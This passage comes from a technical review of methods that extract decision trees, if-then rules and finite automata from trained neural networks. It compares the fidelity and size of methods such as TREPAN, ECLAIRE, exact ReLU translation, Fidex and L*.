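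Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples per node grows, the extracted tree converges to the one that the same procedure would build with unlimited data. A tree of limited size may still have low fidelity to the network, however many samples are used. They also take the fitted distribution as given, although real inputs may differ from it.

In their experiments, the method had higher fidelity than CART on every problem, often by a small margin. For neural networks, they measured agreement by F1 score, which penalises both missed and false positives and has a maximum of 1. The method scored 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 on skin disease, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer.

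The method also gave more consistent trees. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model with 2,000 samples per node, pairs of trees shared 52 percent of their questions on average, compared with 22 percent for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67 and 25 percent. About a third of the questions still changed between runs, so any single question deserves little weight unless it reappears in a second extraction.

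Their most detailed example is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that predicts the risk of diabetes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the extracted tree classified those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was in both the data and the forest. If a hospital used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it could withdraw that care from patients who were at low risk only because they were receiving it.

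### Soft decision trees

Questions about single features suit tables of data, but they work poorly on images, where one pixel means very little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, use questions that depend on the whole input. Each node i has a weight for every input value, and it sends the input x to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

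Here wᵢ is the list of weights, bᵢ is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The number β controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree's answer comes from the most probable leaf.

Because the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust all the nodes together, whereas C4.5 and TREPAN choose one question at a time. Frosst and Hinton found that training tended to get stuck with nodes that sent nearly everything to one side, so they penalized uneven splits, halving the penalty at each level down the tree.

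They trained the trees on a blend of the true labels and the network's output probabilities. Test accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Soft tree trained on labels | Soft tree trained with the network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of Connect 4 games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Capital letters, from numerical measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

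Using the network to train the tree closed about half of the gap on digits but only a sixth on letters. Frosst and Hinton report no fidelity scores, but the rate at which tree and network disagree must lie between the difference in their accuracies and the sum of their error rates. Fidelity is therefore between 96.0 and 97.6 percent on digits, and between 76.9 and 85.1 percent on letters. The letter tree describes the networks used to train it poorly, although Frosst and Hinton meant their trees to replace networks.

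It is less clear whether people can read a soft tree. Frosst and Hinton display each node's weights as an image. One node that separates 3s from 8s responds to the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8, which is easy to understand. But the digit tree has eight levels, so explaining one answer takes eight such images, each with 784 weights. Averaging over all the leaves made the tree slightly more accurate, but they rejected this because every answer would then depend on all 255 nodes.

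Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explain a single prediction by fitting an ordinary decision tree to the network's outputs for nearby inputs. They convert this tree into an equivalent small neural network, then soften and adjust its splits by gradient descent. On several tabular benchmarks, the result matched the original model more closely than linear models or ordinary trees did.

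### Optimal trees under a size limit

Algorithms that choose one test at a time and never go back can miss a good small tree. Suppose a network outputs "true" when exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, and all four combinations are equally likely. Neither feature alone helps predict the output. If a third feature, x3, matches the output 60 percent of the time, an algorithm such as CART will test x3 first. At the next level, x1 and x2 are still useless on their own, so the resulting two-level tree has a fidelity of 60 percent. A tree that tests x1 and then x2 matches the network exactly.

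Exact solvers avoid this by searching all trees within a size limit and proving that none does better on the given examples. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, review two main kinds. Some solvers write the tree as a set of equations and inequalities over whole numbers and pass it to general-purpose optimisation software. Others split the problem into smaller ones, store the solutions for reuse, and skip any branch that cannot beat the best tree so far. Vidal and Ferry point out that either kind could produce surrogates if the user replaced the true labels with the network's answers. The solver would then minimise

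L(g, f) + λR(g)

where L measures the disagreement between the surrogate g and the network f, R measures the size of the surrogate, and λ sets how much fidelity the user will give up for a smaller tree.

The benefit of using optimal trees as surrogates is uncertain. Several studies in the review report that optimal trees are a few percentage points more accurate on new data than trees built by algorithms that choose one question at a time, but those trees were trained on true labels rather than a network's predictions. The proof of optimality also covers only the inputs in the sample, so the user still needs fresh queries to measure fidelity.

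Computing time is the other obstacle. For solvers that store and reuse solutions, it depends mainly on the number of features and possible thresholds, and less on the number of examples. That suits rule extraction, where labelled examples are easy to get. SPLIT saves time by using exact search for the upper levels of the tree and choosing questions one at a time near the leaves. For surrogates of tree ensembles, such as random forests, exact methods can guarantee that the surrogate agrees with the ensemble on every possible input.

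### Choosing the size, the queries and the questions

Anyone extracting a tree has to decide how large it may be. Larger trees usually have higher fidelity, but how much harder they are to read varies. In the 1996 version of TREPAN, Craven raised the limit to 31 questions and the minimum sample to 10,000 inputs per node, and improved the search for questions. Fidelity on promoters rose from 85.7 to 89.1 percent, but the average number of conditions rose from 24 to 106. On voting, fidelity rose by 0.9 percentage points and the average number of conditions rose from 21 to 30.

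Adding questions to a tree sometimes barely improves its fidelity. Craven extracted a tree from a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree had to reproduce only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall. Its first question gave a fidelity of nearly 80 percent, and later ones added little. Many of the network's predicted changes were close to zero, so small differences turned a rise into a fall. When Craven simulated trading on the tree's predictions, the profits closely followed the network's. With a network that controlled elevators, most disagreements between tree and network came in situations where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. Craven suggests adding a third answer, "either", for such cases, which would probably be more useful than a larger tree.

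Because TREPAN adds one question at a time, a single run produces a tree of every size up to the limit. The user can plot fidelity on fresh inputs against tree size and stop where the curve flattens. This control over size is the main advantage of expanding the best node first, because growing the tree one whole level at a time gave about the same fidelity in Craven's tests.

Tree size matters much less if a computer will check the tree and nobody needs to read it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees with about 1,800 questions for each of several cooperating agents, and about 4,200 when the depth limit rises from 15 to 20. But a bigger surrogate is not always more faithful. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a network that chooses how to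 reconnect parts of a power grid. A tree with 100 leaves matched the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test situations, while a forest with 190,628 nodes matched it in only 63.3 percent. They suspect the labels were the cause. They had drawn three actions for each situation at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same situation could have conflicting labels, and the forest may have averaged over them. Labelling each situation with the network's preferred action would remove the conflict.

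The choice of queries depends on which inputs the tree most needs to match the network on. Queries that resemble real data concentrate a small tree's few splits on common cases. Uniform queries, which treat all possible inputs as equally likely, make sense if the tree should be equally faithful everywhere. With uniform queries, TREPAN's fidelity on real test data was clearly lower on three of Craven's six tasks, with the largest drop on the telephone task. When a network controls something step by step, the realistic inputs depend on earlier actions, so algorithms such as VIPER collect queries while the tree is choosing the actions.

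Tests on single features are the easiest to read and to process further. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that turns each path of a tree into a set of linear constraints. The tool can then work out, for example, what a rejected applicant would have to change, even when some facts about the applicant are missing. If the tree is a surrogate, these answers apply to the network only as far as the tree is faithful. The paper defines fidelity for each leaf as the estimated probability that the network gives the same answer as the leaf. Printing that probability beside each rule would warn readers about weak rules even when the overall score is good.

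M-of-n questions are better when the network adds up many pieces of evidence. On the promoter dataset, a TREPAN tree with a single m-of-n question had higher fidelity than much larger trees with single-feature questions. Soft questions suit images, but each one involves every pixel.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) points out that learning decision trees from queries alone is computationally hard, and presents an algorithm that also reads the network's internal values. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, assuming that for each path in the tree, some weighted sum of those values shows whether an input follows that path.

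## Reading rules from the network's weights

A query shows what a network does on one input, whereas the weights determine what it does on every input. Decompositional methods read the weights and internal units, so they can sometimes find rules that hold without exception. Take a unit with four true-or-false inputs, counted as 1 and 0, that fires (gives a true output) when

4a + 4b + 4c + d > 7

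If any two of a, b and c are true, the total is at least 8, so the unit fires. If only one of them is true, the total is at most 4 + 1 = 5, so the unit does not fire. The unit therefore computes exactly the m-of-n rule "at least 2 of {a, b, c}". The input d has a positive weight but never changes the output.

### Subset search

Subset search finds such rules mechanically. It looks for sets of inputs whose weights are enough to make the unit fire whatever the other inputs are. It tries single inputs first, then pairs, then larger sets, and drops any set that contains a smaller one already found. For the unit above, the search goes as follows:

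```
single inputs     a, b, c = 4 and d = 1     none exceeds 7
pairs             ab, ac, bc = 8            three rules
                  ad, bd, cd = 5            not enough
larger sets       abc, abd, acd, bcd, abcd  each contains a pair already found
```

The result is three rules: a and b, a and c, and b and c. If some inputs have negative weights, the search also finds any sets of those inputs that could cancel each rule, and adds the condition that at least one input in each set is false.

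The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so a unit with 30 inputs has more than a billion. Saito and Nakano, who used this kind of search in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule. They still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs, as Towell and Shavlik point out in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993).

A faster search would not solve the problem, because there are too many rules. Suppose a unit fires when at least five of ten conditions hold, and consider an input on which exactly five do. A conjunction that covers this input must require all five, since otherwise it would also cover an input on which only four hold. Each set of five therefore needs its own conjunction, which makes 252 in total. A unit that fires when at least ten of twenty conditions hold needs 184,756.

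### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from subset search often amounted to m-of-n rules written out at length. Their method looks for m-of-n rules directly, in six steps:

1. Group the inputs to each unit by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average for its group.
3. Remove groups that never decide whether the unit fires.
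4. Retrain the units' thresholds with the weights held fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true inputs with the threshold.
6. Convert this into rules without weights, unless that would take more than five rules.

In the example, a, b and c form one group and d another. The first group can contribute 0, 4, 8 or 12, and adding 1 for d never takes the total from below 7 to above it. The method therefore removes d. The remaining condition is that 4 times the number of a, b and c that are true exceeds 7, which holds when at least two of them are true, or 2-of-{a, b, c}.

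Towell and Shavlik also give an example with two groups that both matter. The unit fires when 5.1 times the number true among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number true among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. The last step turns this into three rules:

```
if at least 2 of {B, C, D, E} then A
if at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z} then A
if X and Y and Z then A
```

Plain conjunctions would need 19 rules. The M-of-N method is also faster than subset search, because its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs per unit rather than exponentially.

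### Results on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on networks they built from expert rules. Their system, KBANN, creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules, gives large weights to the links the rules mention and small weights to the others, and then trains the network on examples. Each hidden unit starts with a meaning, so the extracted rules can refer to it by name.

The two tasks were to recognise promoters, using 106 examples, and splice junctions, using 1,000. Splice junctions are the points in DNA that mark where the cell will cut unneeded stretches out of the RNA copy before making a protein. The table shows how often the extracted rules agreed with the networks on the training examples.

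| Task and method | Fidelity | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, subset search | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, subset search | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |

(The 99 percent for promoters must be due to rounding, since overall agreement cannot exceed both of its parts.) Fidelity on new examples may be lower. Subset search produced an average of 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, even with a limit on the number of rules per unit. The M-of-N method extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links. One requires any three of five particular nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) in a certain region, but several others contain weighted counts and are harder to read.

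The rules reproduced only a small share of the networks' errors, so they would be of little help in finding the networks' faults. Towell and Shavlik's explanation is that networks overfit, picking up accidental patterns in the training examples, and that extraction removes many of the small weights responsible. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were even slightly more accurate than the networks, though not significantly so in statistical terms. This is another example of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, since the simplification that makes the rules more accurate also makes them less faithful to the network.

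The expert rules for promoters included conditions on the shape of the DNA, but the extracted rules did not. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the nucleotides in those conditions matter less than biologists had supposed.

An artificial task gave a cleaner test, because the correct rule was known. The rule was "exactly two of six conditions hold", which can be written as 15 conjunctions of six conditions each, or as one rule combining "at least two" with "not at least three". Towell and Shavlik built networks from 15 faulty versions of this rule. Networks from seven of these versions could not learn the training examples. For the other eight, whenever the extracted M-of-N rules classified every example correctly, they were identical to the correct rule.

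Both methods assume that every hidden unit is either fully on or fully off. Suppose an output unit fires when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5, where h1 and h2 are the values of two hidden units. If these values are rounded to 0 or 1, the condition becomes "h1 and h2". When both values are 0.7, they round to 1 and satisfy the rule, but their actual sum is only 1.4, so the output unit does not fire. Validity Interval Analysis avoids this error by working with ranges of values. The M-of-N method also relies on the hidden units keeping their original meanings during training, and Towell and Shavlik designed it only for networks built from rules.

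### Chaining rules through several layers

Most early methods handled a single hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) handles several, working backwards from the output. First, it fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the values of the last hidden layer, which gives rules such as "if h1 is above 0.5 and h2 is at most 0.3 then yes". It then fits further trees that predict each of these conditions from the layer before, substitutes the new rules for the conditions, and repeats this until the rules refer only to the inputs.

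The substitution multiplies the number of rules. If three rules describe when h1 is above 0.5 and four describe when h2 is at most 0.3, the method has to combine each of the three with each of the four, giving 12 rules. A rule with five conditions, each replaced by four rules, becomes 4⁵ = 1,024 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE:

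1. For each hidden layer, fit rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's values.
2. For each of these rules, label every training example by whether all its conditions hold, and fit new rules that predict this label directly from the inputs.
3. Pool the new rules from all the layers and let them vote on each input.

ECLAIRE treats "h1 is above 0.5 and h2 is at most 0.3" as a single condition, so the numbers of rules add up instead of multiplying. It also writes rules for each hidden layer directly in terms of the inputs, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. With the tree algorithm C5.0, a successor to C4.5, its running time is at most proportional to dN³m for d hidden layers, N training examples and at most m units in a layer, while DeepRED's running time can grow exponentially.

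Both methods run examples through the network, record the values of the hidden units, and fit trees to those values rather than reading the weights directly, so the resulting rules are approximate. The methods work much like pedagogical methods, except that they also use the values of hidden units.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and with C5.0 rules fitted directly to the network's predictions on the training examples. The table gives fidelity and the average number of rules.

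| Task | C5.0 on the network's answers | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task, two of ten inputs matter | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules |
| Breast cancer type, by protein markers | 93.0%, 22 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.7%, 48 |
| Breast cancer type, by tissue structure | 89.3%, 13 | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 30 |
| Particle physics, MAGIC data | 85.4%, 58 | 81.0%, 5,143 | 87.4%, 396 |
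| Particle physics, MiniBooNE data | 94.1%, 151 | 86.4%, 263 | 94.6%, 1,485 |
| Capital letters, 26 classes | 60.3%, 468 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 1,219 |

ECLAIRE did better than the DeepRED variant on every task, though only barely on one, and usually with far fewer rules. On the MiniBooNE data, DeepRED's rule set was small only because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to restrict its trees severely to finish within six hours. Its rule counts also varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 16,010 rules on the artificial task, larger than the average. Small changes in the training data can change each tree, and rule counts multiply when the trees are combined, which magnifies the effect.

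The benefit of looking inside the network is less clear. In the artificial task, the answer is yes when exactly one of the first two inputs is above a half. Algorithms that choose one test at a time tend to miss this pattern, and C5.0 gave the same answer every time. The trained network's hidden units had already combined the two inputs, so a test on a single hidden unit could be informative. But on the next four tasks, ECLAIRE outperformed plain C5.0 by two percentage points at most and used two to ten times as many rules. The comparison may also favor ECLAIRE, because C5.0 was given only the training examples, whereas a method such as TREPAN would have queried the network for more.

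ECLAIRE did worse than C5.0 at classifying capital letters. With 26 classes, the conditions of each intermediate rule hold for few examples, and decision trees are poor at learning rare cases. Adding the inputs as an extra layer raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 64.7 percent, but the resulting set had 1,842 rules.

Fitting ECLAIRE's rules to half of the training examples roughly halved both the running time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point.

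### An exact translation

Most modern networks use hidden units called rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs the weighted total of its inputs if that total is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output has no upper limit, so rounding it to 0 or 1 makes little sense. But once we know which units are on (have a positive total), the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the network's inputs, which makes an exact translation into rules possible.

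Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

It answers yes when f(x) is positive. The first unit is on when x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and the second when x1 exceeds x2. These two boundaries are straight lines that divide the plane into four regions:

| First unit | Second unit | f(x) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | no |
| off | on | x2 − x1, which is negative here | no |
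| on | off | x1 + x2 − 1, which is positive here | yes |
| on | on | (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2 − 1 | yes if x2 exceeds 1/2 |

The network can answer yes only in the last two regions, both of which require x1 + x2 to exceed 1. In the last region, x2 must also exceed 1/2. In the third region, x2 is at least as large as x1 and the two add up to more than 1, so x2 exceeds 1/2 automatically. One rule therefore covers everything:

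```
if x1 + x2 > 1 and x2 > 1/2 then yes
otherwise no
```

This rule agrees with the network on every possible pair of numbers, and no sampling was necessary to establish that.

The same procedure works for any feedforward ReLU network. Each combination of on and off units gives one rule, which pairs the input conditions that produce the combination with the weighted sum that gives the output. Combinations whose conditions contradict one another are discarded. For units in later layers, the conditions are found by substituting in the weighted sums from earlier layers. Exact translations also exist for transformers, but they produce programs instead of rules.

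### Why exact rules are long

A network with n hidden units has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, although many of them may be impossible. With one hidden layer and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. For two inputs, the reason is easy to see. Each unit draws a line across the plane. The first line splits the plane in two. The second can cross the first once and so pass through two regions, dividing each of them and adding two. In the same way, the 40th line can add at most 40 regions. Forty units therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 821 regions, far fewer than the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations.

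Even so, 821 regions is a lot for a network with only 161 numbers: two weights and a constant for each of the 40 hidden units, plus 40 weights and a constant for the output. An exact list of regions can be much longer than the list of weights it is meant to explain. When 40 lines produce the maximum number of regions, a region has about four sides on average, so a rule needs about four conditions to locate its region and another to determine the answer, and each condition can test a weighted sum of the inputs.

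More inputs make the problem much worse. With ten inputs and 40 hidden units, the network has 481 weights and biases and up to about 1.2 billion regions. A second hidden layer can divide each region further.

Merging neighbouring regions shortens the rule set when the network gives the same answer in each, as in the two-unit example, where four regions became one rule. The shape of the boundary between yes and no determines how much merging can shorten it. If that boundary has hundreds of separate facets, an exact description has to include them all. A surrogate can be short only if the boundary is simple or if the surrogate omits some of the detail, which lowers its fidelity.

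### Exact rules in practice

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, built exact trees for networks with two hidden layers of five ReLU units. Each split in a tree depends on whether a particular unit is on. They compared these trees with C5.0 trees and with a mixed method, Extended C-Net, which translates the hidden layers exactly but uses C5.0 to predict the answer from the last hidden layer. C5.0 tests single inputs, while the other two methods use weighted sums.

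The exact trees had 100 percent fidelity on all 20 problems. The table shows five of these problems, with sizes given as the average number of rules times the average number of conditions per rule.

| Problem | C5.0 fidelity | C5.0 size | Mixed method fidelity | Mixed method size | Exact tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points inside or outside a circle | 97.5% | 39 × 1.9 | 98.6% | 11 × 6.7 | 13 × 11 |
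| Skin colour in photographs | 91.9% | 48 × 2.6 | 92.6% | 8 × 5.3 | 29 × 11 |
| Occupancy | 99.95% | 2.5 × 1.2 | 99.96% | 2.1 × 6.0 | 13.5 × 11 |
| Particle physics, HIGGS data | 84.9% | 86 × 6.7 | 86.8% | 43 × 9.3 | 110 × 11 |
| Simulated sheepdog, driving the flock | 92.7% | 1,098 × 5.3 | 98.3% | 347 × 4.1 | 282 × 9 |

On the occupancy data, exact extraction raises fidelity by 0.05 percentage points but replaces two or three very short rules with more than a dozen long ones, which few readers would want. Exact extraction is more useful for the sheepdog network. There, C5.0 produced almost four times as many rules as the exact tree and still gave a different output from the network in 7 percent of situations, because it had to approximate sloping boundaries with single-input tests.

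Rule counts alone make the exact trees look more readable than they are. For the skin network, one C5.0 rule classifies a colour as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. The corresponding exact rule has 11 conditions, each of which combines all three colours, such as

−0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23

A reader would learn little more from 11 such conditions than from the weights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the regions on a colour chart instead, which works when only two or three inputs vary.

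Some of this length is avoidable. In the two-class problems, the exact rules have almost exactly 11 conditions each, one for each of the ten hidden units and one for the output. Nguyen and colleagues removed rules with contradictory conditions, but they apparently kept conditions that follow from the others, like those dropped from the two-unit example. A computer can find and delete such conditions, but the weighted sums would remain.

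Reducing the number of rules may also have made them less faithful to the network. Nguyen and colleagues pruned their trees after building them, using a method that normally relies on training examples. The translation is exact for every input before pruning, but a pruned tree can match the network on all the test data and still differ from it in regions where there were no examples.

### Rules from image networks

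Convolutional networks that classify images have far too many units to be translated exactly into rules. In *Fidex and FidexGlo*, Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025) get around this by inserting a fixed layer after the input that rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a limited number of levels. The network's answer can then change only when some pixel crosses a known threshold, so all boundaries between classes can be described by if-then rules made of single-pixel tests.

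An exact set of such rules exists, but it would be far too long to use. Finding good rules is also hard. Golea proved in 1996 that extracting rules from multilayer networks is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly for all networks unless P = NP. Bologna and colleagues settle for rules that cover the training images.

Their first algorithm, Fidex, explains one image. It starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the pixel test that most improves agreement with the network among the training images the rule covers. It stops when agreement is complete or the rule reaches a length limit. Images of 64 by 64 pixels with 255 thresholds per pixel give more than a million possible tests, so Fidex ignores a random 80 to 95 percent of the pixels and thresholds each time it adds a test. The second algorithm, FidexGlo, runs Fidex on every training image and keeps the rules that cover the most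 images until every training image has a rule.

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 6,082 | 5.5 |
| Happy faces | 90.8% | 86.2% | 93.1% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
| Cracks in buildings | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 1,104 | 14.2 |

One extraction took about 13 hours on 128 processors. On digits, the extracted rules are about as accurate as Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, which had 255 nodes. But the individual rules are short, and some make visual sense. Many rules for cracks require a dark pixel near the middle of the image and a bright pixel elsewhere. Bologna and colleagues display each rule over the average of the images it covers, which helps readers see what kind of image the rule picks out.

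The rules for faces reproduce about 87 percent of the network's mistakes. By the accuracy identity for two classes, the network alone is right on 5.8 percent of the test images and the rules alone are right on 1.2 percent. The network is wrong on 9.2 percent, so both are wrong on 8 percent. These rules could be more useful than Towell and Shavlik's for finding faults in the network if there were fewer to read, but there are thousands.

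The fidelity scores also depend on using the network alongside the rules. When an image matches rules for different classes, FidexGlo keeps only those for the class the network predicted. Without the network, the rules would need another way to resolve such conflicts, and their fidelity would probably be lower. Some new images match no rule. For these, Bologna and colleagues suggest running Fidex again to create one, which also requires the network.

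## Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks

If-then rules and decision trees suit networks whose input always has the same number of values. A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers called its state:

new state = g(old state, symbol)

The state is the network's only memory of what it has read. After the last symbol, a final function turns the state into an answer, such as accept or reject. A finite automaton works the same way but has finitely many states, whereas the state of a network with 50 state units can be any point in a region of 50-dimensional space. Extracting an automaton therefore requires deciding which of those points count as the same state.

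### Cutting the state space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a simple way to decide. Each state unit in their networks has a value between 0 and 1. They divide that range into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space of N units into q^N cells, and treat each cell as one state of an automaton. The extraction has five steps:

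1. Start in the cell that contains the network's initial state.
2. Give the network each possible symbol and note which cell it moves to.
3. Do the same from every newly reached cell, starting from the first point that reached it, until no new cells appear.
4. Mark a cell as accepting if the network's output unit exceeds 0.5 there.
5. Merge states that can never lead to different answers. This is called minimisation.

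In their worked example, a network has two state units and q is 3, which gives nine cells. The search reaches six of them. Minimisation reduces these to four states, which record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or already contains three 0s in a row. The automaton accepts every string without three consecutive 0s.

Different values of q can give different automata. Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest automaton that classifies every training string correctly. They tested this advice on a language defined by a random ten-state automaton, using 25 networks with eight state units each. With 1,000 training strings, the average error rates were:

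| Test strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| Random strings of 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| Random strings of 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The networks did worse on long strings because their internal states became less stable as the strings grew. The smallest automata did not have this problem, so they were much more accurate than the networks they came from, which also limits their fidelity. On the longest strings, the error rates imply that automaton and network disagreed about 4.6 percent of the time and that the automaton reproduced almost none of the network's errors. The automaton would therefore be a good replacement for the network but useless for finding its faults. Its advantage in accuracy depended on having enough training data. With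 only 100 training strings, networks and automata both misclassified about 38 percent of the short strings.

Equal intervals become impractical in larger networks, since cutting each of 50 units into just two intervals gives more than 10¹⁵ cells. A common alternative is k-means clustering, which sorts the states the network visits into K groups of nearby points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that serve as the standard benchmark. For the type of network Omlin and Giles used, 75 percent of extractions recovered the correct automaton, with a low of 50 percent on one grammar.

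Wang and colleagues also trained several types of network on data with four wrong labels and measured the fidelity of the extracted automata on three grammars. Fidelity was usually above 90 percent, but for one type of network it was 98, 69 and 40 percent. That network was about 99 percent accurate on all three grammars, so the poor fidelity came mainly from the extraction. Fidelity rose when they used more clusters, which suggests that 20 had been too few. Each figure comes from a single trial.

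### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that methods of this kind can find automata that are not there. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Cells and clusters group states by how close together they are, but nearby states may behave differently later.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part. The output is A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3. Starting from 0.100 and 0.101, the rule gives:

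```
0.100  0.200  0.400  0.800  0.600  0.200  0.400  0.800  0.600
A      A      B      C      B      A      B      C      B

0.101  0.202  0.404  0.808  0.616  0.232  0.464  0.928  0.856
A      A      B      C      B      A      B      C      C
```

The outputs match eight times and then differ, so the two starting points are different states. Smaller cells would not help much, because the gap doubles at every step and halving the width of a cell delays the split by only one step.

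Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three state units, whose output is A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. Kolen started the network from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, some gave A and others B. After 17 they were spreading out along a sheet, and within 50 they covered the whole attractor, the set of states in which the network ends up. An extraction method that put the original ball in one cell would produce a state that seems to lead to A or B at random, although the network is deterministic. Kolen adds that telling a nondeterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with many is very difficult and probably intractable.

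The network is a demonstration and receives no input, so it shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common in networks trained to recognise a language. Wang and colleagues found that randomly changing a network's starting state had little effect on the extracted automaton once there were enough clusters. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that states within a cluster stay together over long strings.

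Kolen's other argument is that the apparent complexity of a system's grammar depends on how the system is observed. In the example, a point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is in the right half (r) or the left half (l). The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and each run differs in length from the previous one by at most one symbol. The length of the runs depends on the speed. If we pool the records of points moving at many different speeds, the runs can have any length, and no finite automaton can check that they match, because it cannot count without limit. A context-free grammar, which is a more powerful kind of description, can capture the match. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same motion produces three runs of nearly equal length, and even a context-free grammar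 cannot match all three.

This example depends on pooling many speeds. A single point at a fixed speed produces runs of only a few lengths, which a finite automaton can describe. Researchers who study a network that accepts or rejects strings also cannot choose how to divide its outputs, but they do choose the cells and choose to look for a finite automaton, so part of Kolen's point still applies.

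Kolen accepts that none of this may matter if the network is used only to design an automaton and then discarded. Omlin and Giles's results support that exception, since their best automata were useful because they behaved differently from the networks on long strings.

### Learning states from future behaviour

Kolen also pointed out that efficient algorithms for learning finite automata already existed, and cited one that Dana Angluin had published in 1987. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied that algorithm, L*, to the networks themselves. L* uses two kinds of query:

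- A membership query asks whether the language contains a given string. Running the network on the string gives the answer.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the reply must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, works through an example in which the language consists of "ab" repeated any number of times, including zero. From membership queries, L* learns that the language contains the empty string and "ab" but not "a", "b" or "aa". Two states are enough to explain this:

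```
state A (accept): on a go to R, on b go to R
state R (reject): on a stay in R, on b go to A
```

This automaton wrongly accepts "bb", which the equivalence query returns as a counterexample. The strings "a" and "b" had seemed alike because the language contains neither. But adding a "b" to each gives "ab", which is in the language, and "bb", which is not. L* therefore starts to record what happens after a further "b":

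| String so far | In the language? | In the language after a further "b"? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no |
| a | no | yes |
| b | no | no |

The three rows are all different, so the new automaton has three states, and it is correct. L* separates two states only when it has found a continuation that leads to different answers. This is in effect the definition of a state that Kolen's objection relies on.

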